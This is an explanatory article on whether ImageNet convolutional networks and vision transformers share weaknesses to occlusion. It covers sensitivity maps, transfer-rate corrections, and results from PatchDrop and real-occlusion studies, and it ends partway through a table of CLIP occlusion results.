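# Whether ImageNet classifiers of different architectures share the same weaknesses to occlusion

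## Image classifiers, occlusion and attack: the basic terms

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 2012 competition version has 1,000 classes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are accurate on ordinary photographs, but covering a small, well-chosen part of a picture can often make them return a wrong label, even when a person would still recognise the object at once. The two dominant families of design are convolutional networks and vision transformers. They combine the parts of a picture in different ways, so it is an open question whether they depend on the same parts.

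### What the classifier computes

An ImageNet classifier usually takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in all), each with a red, green and blue value. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained their networks on 1.28 million photographs and evaluated them on 50,000 others, called the validation set. Researchers now usually take their test images for attacks from this set.

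The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the 1,000 logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_{1000}(x)$ for an image $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The classifier's probabilities add up to one, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. The probability of the true class can therefore fall either because its own logit fell or because another class's logit rose. A fall causes an error only if another class ends up with a higher probability. If covering the dog's ear lowers the probability of "pomeranian" from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer is still "pomeranian", because the other classes total only 0.45.

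### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights (often 3 by 3), across an image. It computes a weighted sum at every position, which gives a map of where each filter's pattern occurs. The weights are the same at every position, so an object shifted left produces the same response further left. Later layers run their filters over the maps from earlier layers. In between, pooling steps shrink the maps by keeping only the largest or the average value of each small neighbourhood, so a value deep in the network depends on a much larger part of the image than a value near the input. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined an eight-layer network of this kind and found responses to corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces in the fourth and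 entire objects in the fifth.

ResNet-50, from He and colleagues, is the convolutional network that researchers most often attack as a baseline. Its first filters and a pooling step reduce the image to maps of 56 by 56, and three further reductions shrink them to 7 by 7. The network then averages each of its 2,048 final maps over the 49 positions and passes the averages to a single layer that computes the logits. Each block of layers adds its input to its output, a shortcut that made it practical to train networks of 50 layers or more. VGG-16 is older and simpler, a stack of 3 by 3 filters without shortcuts. DenseNet-121 feeds the maps from each layer to all later layers in the same block.

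ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started with a ResNet and changed it step by step to resemble a transformer, but without adding attention, the transformer's central operation. The resulting network divides the image into separate squares of 4 by 4 pixels and uses 7 by 7 filters.

### Vision transformers

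*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, by adapting a design for processing text. The version ViT-B/16 ("B" for the base size) cuts the image into a grid of 14 by 14 squares, each 16 pixels wide. It turns each of the 196 squares into a token, which is a list of 768 numbers, and adds a learned code for the square's position. The literature also calls these squares "patches", but they are different from adversarial patches. One extra token, the class token, stands for no part of the image and collects the information the model uses to classify the image.

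Twelve layers then mix the tokens by self-attention. For each token, a layer computes a weight for every other token based on the contents of both, then forms a weighted sum. A token from one corner of the picture can therefore use information from the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers to connect the two. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the class token alone.

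*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) stresses a further difference. A convolutional filter has the same weights whatever the picture contains, while attention weights depend on the content. In principle, this lets a transformer give little weight to a blank square. It also lets one misleading square directly influence every other token, so the design alone does not show which family should suffer more from a local change.

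DeiT has essentially the same layout as ViT, but its training method gets good accuracy from ImageNet alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had needed far larger collections, of 14 to 300 million images, to get the best results from ViT. Swin, described by Liu and colleagues, differs more from ViT. It starts from squares of 4 by 4 pixels, restricts attention to local windows and shrinks its feature maps in stages as a convolutional network does. Swin is therefore closer to convolutional networks than ViT and DeiT are, while ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows from transformer designs.

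The families also differ in how they are usually trained, and the effects of training can be mistaken for effects of architecture. Liu and colleagues retrained an ordinary ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, and its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the network's design. That recipe includes Random Erasing, which overwrites a rectangle of the training image, and CutMix, which replaces a rectangle with a piece of another image. Training on thousands of such images may well make a model better at classifying occluded ones. When a DeiT withstands occlusion better than a ResNet-50 with its original training, the cause could therefore be either the attention or the recipe.

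### Occlusion, adversarial patch and faint perturbation

An occlusion overwrites part of the image, so that the content there is lost. Let $M$ be a mask with the value 1 on the covered pixels and 0 on the rest, and $c$ the covering colour. The occluded image is

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M\,c$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, characterise an occlusion by its position, size, shape and colour. An attacker can hold some of these fixed and search over the others.

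An occlusion's size is usually given as a percentage of the image's pixels. On a 224 by 224 image, 2% is about 1,003 pixels, or a square of about 32 by 32, one seventh of the image's width. Such a square covers exactly four of ViT's tokens if it lines up with the grid, and touches nine if it is misaligned in both directions. The same area can also be spread across scattered lines. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) builds its occlusions from thin rotated rectangles. In the main experiments, these are 24 pixels long and 2 wide at the 2% setting, so about twenty-one of them cover 2% of the image if they do not overlap. The 2% is nominal, because the program stops adding rectangles once the average coverage over the whole batch of images reaches 2%. Images on which the attack succeeded after the first few rectangles lower that average, so an image that needs more rectangles can end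 up with more than 2% of its pixels covered.

An adversarial patch is also a visible local region, but the attacker optimises its individual pixels to form a texture that raises the logit of a wrong class. A grey square over a dog's face mainly hides the face, while a patch in the same place also adds evidence for something that isn't in the photograph. The patch can therefore work even in an empty corner of the background, where a grey square would hide nothing important. The distinction between occlusion and patch attacks is not perfectly sharp, because Gupta and colleagues' program picks a random colour for each rectangle, and twenty rectangles in chosen colours already form a crude texture.

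A faint perturbation leaves everything visible. It may alter every pixel in the image, but each value by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

A common limit is 4/255, or four steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change people rarely notice. Some researchers instead limit the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares). Guo and colleagues point out that occlusion does not fit this way of measuring. A black square on a white wall changes pixel values from 255 to 0, about 64 times the 4/255 limit, and an $\varepsilon$ large enough to allow that would allow every possible image. Applying results about faint perturbations to occlusion therefore requires separate evidence.

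### The occlusion-sensitivity map

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or merely guessed from the surroundings. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the network's output at each position. If $y$ is the true class and $x_{(u,v)}$ the image with the square at position $(u,v)$, the fall in probability there is

$$S(u,v) = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{(u,v)})$$

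and the values of $S$ over all positions form the occlusion-sensitivity map. (Zeiler and Fergus plotted $p_y(x_{(u,v)})$ itself, from which one reads off the fall.) It is one kind of vulnerability map, a chart of the harm that a local change does at each position.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) shows three photographs in which a grey square was moved across the image to cover one part at a time. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball" as long as the ball remained in view. In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the fifth layer was to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on a wheel. These examples illustrate the method, but three photographs and one network are too few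 to show how classifiers behave in general.

The procedure needs no access to a model's structure, weights or gradients, which *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes as an advantage over rival methods. It therefore applies to both convolutional networks and transformers. In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) ran it with a 32-pixel square on ResNet-50, a ViT and a later version of Swin. They give a step size of one pixel, which would produce 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, but they report roughly 9,216, which is closer to what a two-pixel step would produce.

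A comparison of two models' maps depends on the size of the square and the formula used to measure the fall in score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) includes maps made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide, or 0.2% to 16% of a 224 by 224 image, and settles on 35 pixels as a good visual compromise between sharpness and smoothness. It also points out places where covering the image raises the class score, perhaps because a competing object was there. Valois and colleagues use the relative fall, $1 - p_y(x_{(u,v)})/p_y(x)$. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 is larger than a drop from 0.3 to 0.1 in absolute terms (0.3 against 0.2) but smaller in relative terms (0.33 against 0.67), so two models that differ only in confidence can appear to differ in where, or how badly, they are weak.

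Valois and colleagues raise the deeper worry that photographs with a blank square differ from those in the training set, so part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar square rather than the loss of what it covers. The map also shows the effect of only one square at a time. If either of a dog's eyes is enough for the right answer, neither will stand out on the map, but an attacker who covers both may succeed.

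### Success rates and kinds of access

The attack success rate is the share of tested images on which the attack changes the model's answer to a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues start from 500 validation images that the model labels correctly, so the rate excludes errors it would have made anyway. When they test the altered images on a second model, they count any change in its answer. This measure is looser because the second model may have been wrong about the original image. Most figures in this literature are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong class. Targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong class chosen in advance, are usually much harder.

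A success rate also depends on how long the attacker searches, and a failed search does not prove that the classifier is safe. Proving safety requires showing that the classifier's answer stays the same for every permitted position of the occlusion, a property Guo and colleagues call local occlusion robustness. They prove that checking this property is NP-complete even for simple fully connected networks, so no known method is fast in all cases.

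Attacks also depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In the "white-box" setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to lower the probability of the true class fastest. Attackers usually create faint perturbations and patch textures by following this gradient.

In a query-only attack, the attacker submits images and reads the model's output. Gupta and colleagues' attack is of this kind, and it needs the probabilities or logits as well as the label. At each step, it tries 25 random rectangles and keeps the one that gives the true class the lowest probability. Once the rectangles reach the coverage threshold, it removes one at a time, tries 25 replacements and accepts any that improve on the original, for up to 5,000 or 10,000 rounds.

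An attacker who cannot even query the target model can find an attack on their own source model and use it unchanged on the target, which is called transfer. Transfer gives the most direct evidence of whether two models share a weakness, because a query attack starts over on each model and can succeed on both with occlusions in quite different places.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train the model on attacked images. At each training step, the program looks for a perturbation $\delta$ within the allowed limit that makes the model's error on the image as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on that altered image, with the true label unchanged:

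$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The limit nearly always allows only faint perturbations. Gupta and colleagues attack two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. With colour values running from 0 to 1, one version has a limit of 4/255 on the change to each value, and the other has a limit of 3.0 on the overall length of the change. An occlusion that covers 2% of the image and shifts every colour value beneath it by half the range has a length of about 27. Neither model's adversarial training included perturbations that large, and the training objective does not guarantee how either model would respond to them.

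## Four senses in which a weakness can be shared

Gupta and colleagues ran their stroke attack on four further networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and it succeeded on at least 98.4% of the images for each. They take this to suggest a "broadly shared vulnerability" among vision models. In the same appendix, they test images altered to attack one model on another model, and the attack works less well, particularly between convolutional networks and transformers. The two results are compatible because a query attack can succeed on two models by using quite different occlusions.

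### Four claims about a pair of models

Let $x \oplus m$ stand for image $x$ with occlusion $m$ applied, $y$ for the true class and $F(x)$ for the answer of model $F$. Common susceptibility is the claim that each model has some fatal occlusion of the permitted size:

$$\text{for every } F \text{ there is an } m \text{ such that } F(x \oplus m) \neq y$$

If we swap the order of the quantifiers ("there is an $m$ such that, for every $F$..."), we get a much stronger claim, that a single occlusion makes every model fail. Separate searches on each model can support only the weaker claim, that each model fails under some occlusion.

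An occlusion $m_A(x)$ that a search found on model A transfers to model B if $B(x \oplus m_A(x)) \neq y$. Low transfer does not rule out an occlusion of $x$ that makes both models fail. The search stops as soon as A fails, so it may well stop at an occlusion that works only on A when a different one would have worked on both.

A third claim is that the two models' vulnerability maps agree on the same image. One can measure this by the overlap between their worst positions, or by the correlation over all positions:

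$$\rho(x) = \operatorname{corr}_{(u,v)}\big(S_A(u,v),\, S_B(u,v)\big)$$

Maps can agree without any transfer. Suppose a grey square over a dog's face cuts the probability of the right breed from 0.6 to 0.2 on A and from 0.95 to 0.55 on B. Both maps peak at the face, but B still gives the right answer and A probably doesn't. An occlusion can also transfer when the maps disagree. If it is made of twenty strokes, a few that had little effect on A may cover the parts of the image that B depends on.

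The remaining claim, a frame-fixed weakness found in many models, is about averages over images. Place the same square $m_{(u,v)}$ at the same position in every image of a set $D$ and count the errors:

$$W_F(u,v) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x \oplus m_{(u,v)}) \neq y\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a high $W_F$ near the centre for every model may only show that the models need the subject to be visible, not that they share a weakness at the centre of the frame. Two models could have identical averages and still fail at different points of the object in each photograph. Models that fail at the same places as each other in each photograph will still have flat averages if the subjects are scattered around the frame. A weakness fixed to the frame would stay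 at the same position in the frame when the picture is shifted.

### Universal across images, universal across models

The word "universal" hides a similar ambiguity. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint perturbation $v$ that changes a network's answer on most images:

$$\Pr_x\big[F(x+v) \neq F(x)\big] \geq 1-\delta, \qquad \|v\| \leq \xi$$

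Here $\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation $v$, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which $v$ may fail to change the classifier's answer. The program went through 10,000 training images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ failed to change the answer on an image, the program added the smallest further change that would, then trimmed the total back to the limit. In one version, the limit was 10 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

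With that limit, the perturbation for GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, changed GoogLeNet's prediction on 78.9% of the validation images, which is universality across images for a single model. On five other convolutional networks, the same perturbation changed between 39.2% and 46.2% of the predictions, which is evidence of universality across models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore call their perturbations "doubly universal". *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) claims a "triply universal" attack, one that also works on networks trained on a different dataset.

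An occlusion weakness can easily be universal across images without being universal across models, or the reverse. A frame-fixed weakness affects one model across images but may be absent from every other model. When a searched occlusion transfers, it works on other models to some extent, though it may have no effect on a different photograph.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that one network has many universal perturbations. They computed five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the images, and no two were close to parallel (their normalised inner products never exceeded 0.1, where identical directions would give 1). So two searches can return quite different attacks even on the same model, and finding different occlusions for A and B is, on its own, weak evidence that they have different weaknesses.

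### The transfer matrix and two corrections

To turn transfer into a rate, take the set $D_{AB}$ of images that both models classify correctly before the attack. Then

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|D_{AB}|} \sum_{x \in D_{AB}} \mathbf{1}\big[B(x \oplus m_A(x)) \neq y\big]$$

For several models, these rates form a transfer matrix with one row per source model and one column per target model. The diagonal holds the success rates of direct attacks, in which the source and target are the same model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) proposes such a matrix for patch positions.

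The matrix need not be symmetric. Suppose A fails at 10 positions and B fails at 40, including all of A's. B then fails at every position found on A, but A fails at only a quarter of those found on B. The universal perturbations were asymmetric in this way. The one computed on VGG-16 changed 63.4% of the answers of a smaller network, VGG-F, while the one computed on VGG-F changed only 42.1% of VGG-16's.

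A raw transfer rate is hard to interpret, because it also depends on how fragile the target is. A fragile target will fail under almost any occlusion, including one found on a model with which it has nothing in common. Excess transfer removes this general damage by subtracting $R(B)$, the success rate on B of randomly placed occlusions that match the searched ones in size, shape and colour:

$$E(A \to B) = T(A \to B) - R(B)$$

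A tough target creates the opposite problem, as transfer to it may be low simply because every attack on it does badly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue for stricter transfer tests and report a normalised rate, which divides by the success rate $S(B)$ of a direct attack on the target:

$$N(A \to B) = \frac{T(A \to B)}{S(B)}$$

For VGG-16 and VGG-F, normalising gives 63.4/93.7 = 0.68 in one direction and 42.1/78.3 = 0.54 in the other. The fragility of VGG-F therefore explains only part of the asymmetry.

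The corrections can reverse a ranking. For example, a fragile target might have a transfer rate ($T$) of 40%, a random rate ($R$) of 30% and a direct rate ($S$) of 100%, while a tough one has 20%, 2% and 40%. Raw transfer is twice as high for the fragile target, but the tough target has higher excess transfer (18 points against 10) and higher normalised transfer (0.5 against 0.4). Normalising alone is not enough, because random occlusion would also have done three quarters of the damage behind the fragile target's 0.4. Applying both corrections, $(T-R)/(S-R)$, gives 0.14 for the fragile target and 0.47 for the tough one.

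### An example with 196 cells

ViT-B/16 divides an image into 14 by 14 = 196 cells. Suppose that two models, A and B, each fail when an occlusion covers any one of their own ten cells in this grid. A search on A finds one of A's ten cells. If the two sets of cells are unrelated, the chance that covering this cell also makes B fail is 10/196, or about 5%.

Now suppose the object in the photograph fills 40 cells and both sets lie inside it. The chance rises to 10/40, or 25%, although the models still share only a reliance on the object, which any competent classifier must have. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which both models have the same ten cells. The values are averages over all the ways of placing the cells.

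| | Unrelated sets, anywhere in the image | Unrelated sets, both inside the object | The same ten cells, inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-cell occlusion can fool each model | yes | yes | yes |
| Chance that some cell is fatal to both | 42% | 96% | 100% |
| Transfer from A to B | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Random cell in the image, tried on B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Random cell in the object, tried on B | 5% | 25% | 25% |
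| Transfer minus random in the image | 0 points | 20 points | 95 points |
| Transfer minus random in the object | 0 points | 0 points | 75 points |
| Correlation of the two maps over the whole image | 0 | 0.21 | 1 |

Common susceptibility is complete in all three columns, so it does not distinguish them. Whether a common fatal cell exists is hardly more informative, because one is nearly certain to exist even in the middle column, where the models share no preference within the object. The correlation of 0.21 in that column arises entirely because both maps are blank over the background, and it disappears when computed over the object's 40 cells alone.

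### Controls for position and for the choice of images

The minimum control is an occlusion placed at random over the whole image. It must closely match the searched occlusion in both area and shape. In the example, four scattered random cells would hit at least one of B's ten fatal cells about 19% of the time, against 5% for a single cell. If B's fatal cells lie in a clump, four scattered cells will hit it more often than a compact block of four will. Gupta and colleagues' transfer test has no comparison with randomly placed strokes, so we can't tell from their rates how much of the effect comes from the source model and how much from covering about 2% of the picture with coloured lines.

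Comparing transfer with random placement within the object tests something narrower, whether the two models depend on the same parts of the object. In the middle column of the table, an attacker gains 20 points over blind placement by searching on A. That gain is real, but the attacker could have had it without any source model, by looking at the photograph and aiming at the object. Only transfer above the within-object rate shows that the models depend on the same parts. This control needs an outline of the object, and it will be too strict or too lenient if the outline is wrong. It also treats all parts of the object alike. Two models may both depend more on a dog's face than on its flank because the face distinguishes the breed, and a person would choose the face too.

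Requiring both models to classify the images correctly beforehand can change the measured success rate. Gupta and colleagues count any change in the second model's answer, including changes to answers that were already wrong. Suppose that model was wrong on 15 of 100 images, and the occlusions change its answer on 9 of those and on 17 of the other 85. Its answer changes on 26% of all images, but the attack succeeds on only 20% (17 of 85) of the images it originally got right. Some of the other nine changes may be corrections.

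A common set leaves out the harder images, and each added model excludes more of them. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, kept only the images that all seven of their models, ranging from AlexNet to two vision transformers, classified correctly. This left 19,025 images, about 38% of the validation set. Transfer rates from studies with different common sets are therefore not directly comparable.

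### Image difficulty

Models also tend to misclassify the same images, even without an attack. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared thirteen networks based on an 18-layer ResNet, varying factors such as the architecture, the optimiser, the order of the training data and the initial weights. All thirteen were right on 48.2% of the validation images and all thirteen were wrong on 14.3%, leaving 37.5% that some got right and others got wrong. Their average accuracy was 69%, so if their errors had been independent and the images equally difficult, all thirteen would have been right on only about 0.8% of the images.

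They then tested eleven models chosen to differ as much as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They called an image "trivial" if at least ten models classified it correctly and "impossible" if at least ten got it wrong. By this definition, 46.0% of the images were trivial, 11.5% were impossible and 42.5% lay in between. Mislabelled photographs explain only a small part of this pattern. People who saw one trivial and one impossible image side by side could tell which was which 81% of the time.

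For pairs of models, Meding and colleagues use a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. It came to around 0.7 for the ResNet-18 variants. At 69% accuracy, this means that two networks are right or wrong together on about 87% of images, where independence would give 57%. After Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, consistency fell sharply and in many cases approached zero. Part of that fall probably comes from the selection itself. With only two models, removing every image on which they agree would leave nothing but disagreements, and a milder form of the same effect must remain with eleven or thirteen.

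Changing the architecture lowered error consistency no more than a change as minor as the random behaviour of the graphics hardware. Low transfer from a ResNet-50 to a ViT is therefore evidence about architecture only if transfer is clearly higher between two ResNet-50s trained separately with the same recipe.

Meding and colleagues studied unaltered photographs, so their percentages don't measure shared weakness to occlusion. But images that are harder to classify are also easier to attack, at least with perturbations spread over the whole image. Ozbulak and colleagues studied 19,025 images that seven models all classified correctly. Random noise or a uniform shift in brightness changed the label of 9,615 of them on at least one model, with a limit on each pixel of 38/255, far above the usual 4/255. Ozbulak and colleagues then sorted the images by the ratio of the second-highest class probability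 to the highest, which is near zero when the answer is clear-cut. Perturbations found on a large vision transformer fooled AlexNet on 34.2% of the images. With the same two models and the same attack, the rate was 1.7% on the most clear-cut tenth and 88.2% on the least clear-cut tenth.

Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random 10,000 times and found that transfer rates could differ by up to 12.5 points between the highest and lowest draws. That range is about what sampling error would produce across so many draws. With 500 images and a rate near 30%, the standard error is about 2 points, so small gaps between entries of a transfer matrix could easily be due to chance.

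Differences in image difficulty can make two models appear to share weak positions when they don't. Suppose the models' weak positions are unrelated, and a random occlusion makes either model fail 60% of the time on half the images, which are fragile, and 2% of the time on the other half, which are sturdy. The overall random rate is then 31%. If a researcher places one random occlusion on each image, keeps only the cases in which A fails and tries those on B, nearly all the remaining images are fragile and B fails on 58% of them. The 27-point gap between this transfer rate and the overall random rate comes entirely from image difficulty. Researchers can avoid this error by measuring the random rate on exactly the images used for the transfer rate, and preferably reporting both rates separately for clear-cut and doubtful images.

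The wrong answers can help separate the two explanations. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* that 71% of the perturbed images that transferred were assigned to one of the original image's five highest-ranked classes. Of the transferred images that originally showed dogs or their close relatives, about 85% were classified as another member of the same group. Many transferred images are thus mistaken for a similar class, an error that any model is likely to make on an ambiguous image.

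Averages over images also hide variation in which source model works best. According to *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023), one source model is usually the best overall for a given target, but another would have worked better on about 40% of images.

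## How much occlusion each architecture withstands, at random and under search

DeiT transformers still label most photographs correctly with a random half of the image blacked out, but for nearly every photograph, a search can find a few thin strokes that make them misclassify it. Older convolutional networks tolerate far less random occlusion, and the search succeeds against them about as often.

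### Squares removed at random

Naseer and colleagues divided each of the 50,000 validation images into a 14 by 14 grid and blacked out some of the squares, a procedure they call PatchDrop. With a random half of the squares gone, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of almost the same size (22 million weights against 23 million), classified 70% correctly. The larger DeiT-B still reached 37% with 90% of the squares gone.

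They also removed squares according to their content. They located the main object with DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels whose attention tends to focus on the foreground. One version of the test removed the squares with the most foreground information, and another removed those with the least. Half of the foreground information may be in only a tenth of the pixels. The transformers did better than ResNet-50 in both versions. Because the squares were selected using DINO, the removal was not tuned to the weaknesses of the model under test.

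Occlusion also changes ResNet-50's internal features more than DeiT-B's. Naseer and colleagues correlated each model's final features for the original image with those for the occluded one. With a quarter of the squares removed, the correlation was 0.32 for ResNet-50 and 0.90 for DeiT-B. With three quarters removed, it was 0.07 for ResNet-50 and 0.56 for DeiT-B. DeiT-B's later layers concentrated their attention weights on the squares still visible.

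PatchDrop suits these transformers in one respect, because each removed square coincides with exactly one token and every other token enters the network clean. ResNet-50 instead averages 49 positions in its final maps, each corresponding to a block of about two by two squares. When half the squares are removed at random, a given block is intact only 6% of the time, which leaves about three clean positions out of 49. Even that is an overestimate, because each position draws on a much wider area than its own block.

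### Newer convolutional networks

DeiT and ResNet-50 differ in training and general design as well as in attention, so *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) compared ConvNeXt and Swin, which have very similar training recipes. It used five pairs of models, and the two models in each pair were matched in size and differed by less than one percentage point in ImageNet accuracy.

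In a repeat of the random PatchDrop test, ConvNeXt kept a large part of its accuracy even with 50% of the squares removed. Swin was slightly ahead of ConvNeXt up to 50% and far ahead beyond it. According to the repeat study's reading of the earlier results, four older convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and SqueezeNet) had lost half their accuracy with about 10% of the squares removed and all of it at about 40%.

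Convolution alone therefore doesn't explain why ResNet-50 collapses. ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in both training and design, so its tolerance could come from either. Its first layer may help, because it cuts the image into separate squares of 4 by 4 pixels. A removed square of 16 by 16 pixels covers exactly sixteen of these, so the neighbouring ones enter the network unaffected, much as they do in a transformer. Swin's lead over ConvNeXt when much of the image is removed is better evidence that attention has an effect, since the two models are otherwise so similar.

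A conference abstract by King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact*, reports a similar result. They drew horizontal lines over 80 objects to hide about a quarter of each. Transformers withstood this far better than standard convolutional networks such as ResNet, but ConvNeXt was about as robust as the transformers.

### Objects in front of other objects

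Black squares on a grid poorly imitate ordinary occlusion, where one object stands in front of another. Ruiz and colleagues built a simulated kitchen with 92 object models under 27 kinds of lighting, and moved an obstacle from left to right between the camera and the object. The obstacle was a stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block, none of which is an ImageNet class.

Ruiz and colleagues took the images that each model classified correctly without an obstacle and measured the share it still classified correctly with one, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the model's top five. This separated the effect of occlusion from any difference in how well the models, which were trained on real photographs, handled simulated images. For both architectures, the share fell steeply as the obstacle approached the centre. Every Swin model kept more of its correct answers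 than its ConvNeXt partner when the obstacle was directly in front of the object, and Swin was slightly ahead for many lesser occlusions.

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, used real occlusion. They cut individual objects out of video frames to get 88,000 images in 23 classes. Each image is labelled by whether none, up to half or more than half of the object is hidden. They fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet, using only unoccluded images. They also made artificial versions by placing boxes and other shapes over unoccluded objects. The table gives accuracies without extra augmentation. "Share kept" is accuracy under heavy real occlusion divided by accuracy without occlusion.

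| Model | No occlusion | Real, up to half hidden | Real, over half hidden | Share kept | Black boxes, over half hidden | Zebra-print boxes, over half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% | 57% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% | 59% | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| ResNeXt-50 (a later relative of ResNet) | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.6% | 61% | 57.4% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 60% | 25.8% | 15.6% |
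| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 67% | 74.8% | 35.9% |
| Swin-B | 89.1% | 75.1% | 59.4% | 67% | 78.5% | 76.2% |

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that all the models lose accuracy at about the same rate, so the best model on clear images is also the best on occluded ones. This is nearly true in percentage points, with losses of 29 to 33 points under heavy real occlusion. DeiT and Swin keep a somewhat larger share of their original accuracy than the convolutional networks do, but ViT does not. The difference is small compared with the gap between 0.1% and 70% in the PatchDrop test. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), a benchmark of unusual viewing conditions, also found that switching between convolutional networks and transformers has only a small effect on robustness to partial occlusion.

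Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, because occlusion hides information from people and models alike. Kassaw and colleagues asked twenty people to label 200 images each and excluded the two weakest participants. The other 18 averaged 94.7% accuracy without occlusion and 80.0% with more than half of the object hidden. On the same images, Swin trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, scored 94.0% and 77.2%.

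The models differ much more under artificial boxes than under real occluders, and the differences don't follow the split between the two families. Under heavy black boxes, ViT falls from 80.0% to 25.8%, far below VGG-16, while DeiT stays at 74.8%. Since ViT and DeiT have similar layouts, the difference must come largely from their weights, whether from pretraining or from fine-tuning. Kassaw and colleagues use a statistical test to argue that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when ranking models, but the test shows only that the rankings are not random. Among the 14 configurations they ranked under light occlusion, plain ViT came eighth with real occluders and last with every artificial kind.

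The pattern on the box also matters. DeiT is less than half as accurate under zebra-print boxes as under black ones, but the print hardly affects Swin. *OASIC* (2026) likewise found that vegetation and rubble harm a model trained without occlusion more than smoke or plain grey does. A patterned occluder hides the object and also adds a pattern that the classifier can respond to.

### Solid and scattered occlusion

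van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, varied how the covered pixels were arranged. Their models were versions of CLIP, which can classify images by matching them to class names without being trained on those classes. The task was to recognise 18 types of military vehicle, so the results bear on ImageNet classifiers only by analogy.

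Parts of each picture were painted grey, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. The score for each occlusion pattern was the accuracy averaged over all levels, divided by the accuracy on unoccluded images. A convolutional version based on ResNet-50 and a transformer, ViT-B/16, both started from 34.8% accuracy.

| Pattern of occlusion | Convolutional CLIP (RN50x4) | Transformer CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Transformer CLIP (ViT-B/16) |
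|---|---|---|---|
| One edge sliding across the image | 72.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Six vertical bars | 50.0% | 60.6% | 54.5% |
| Random cells of a 10 by 10 grid | 48.9% | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| Thin streaks, like rain | 32.6% | 45.9% | 54.7% |
| Small dots, like snow | 38.2% | 50.2% | 60.0% |

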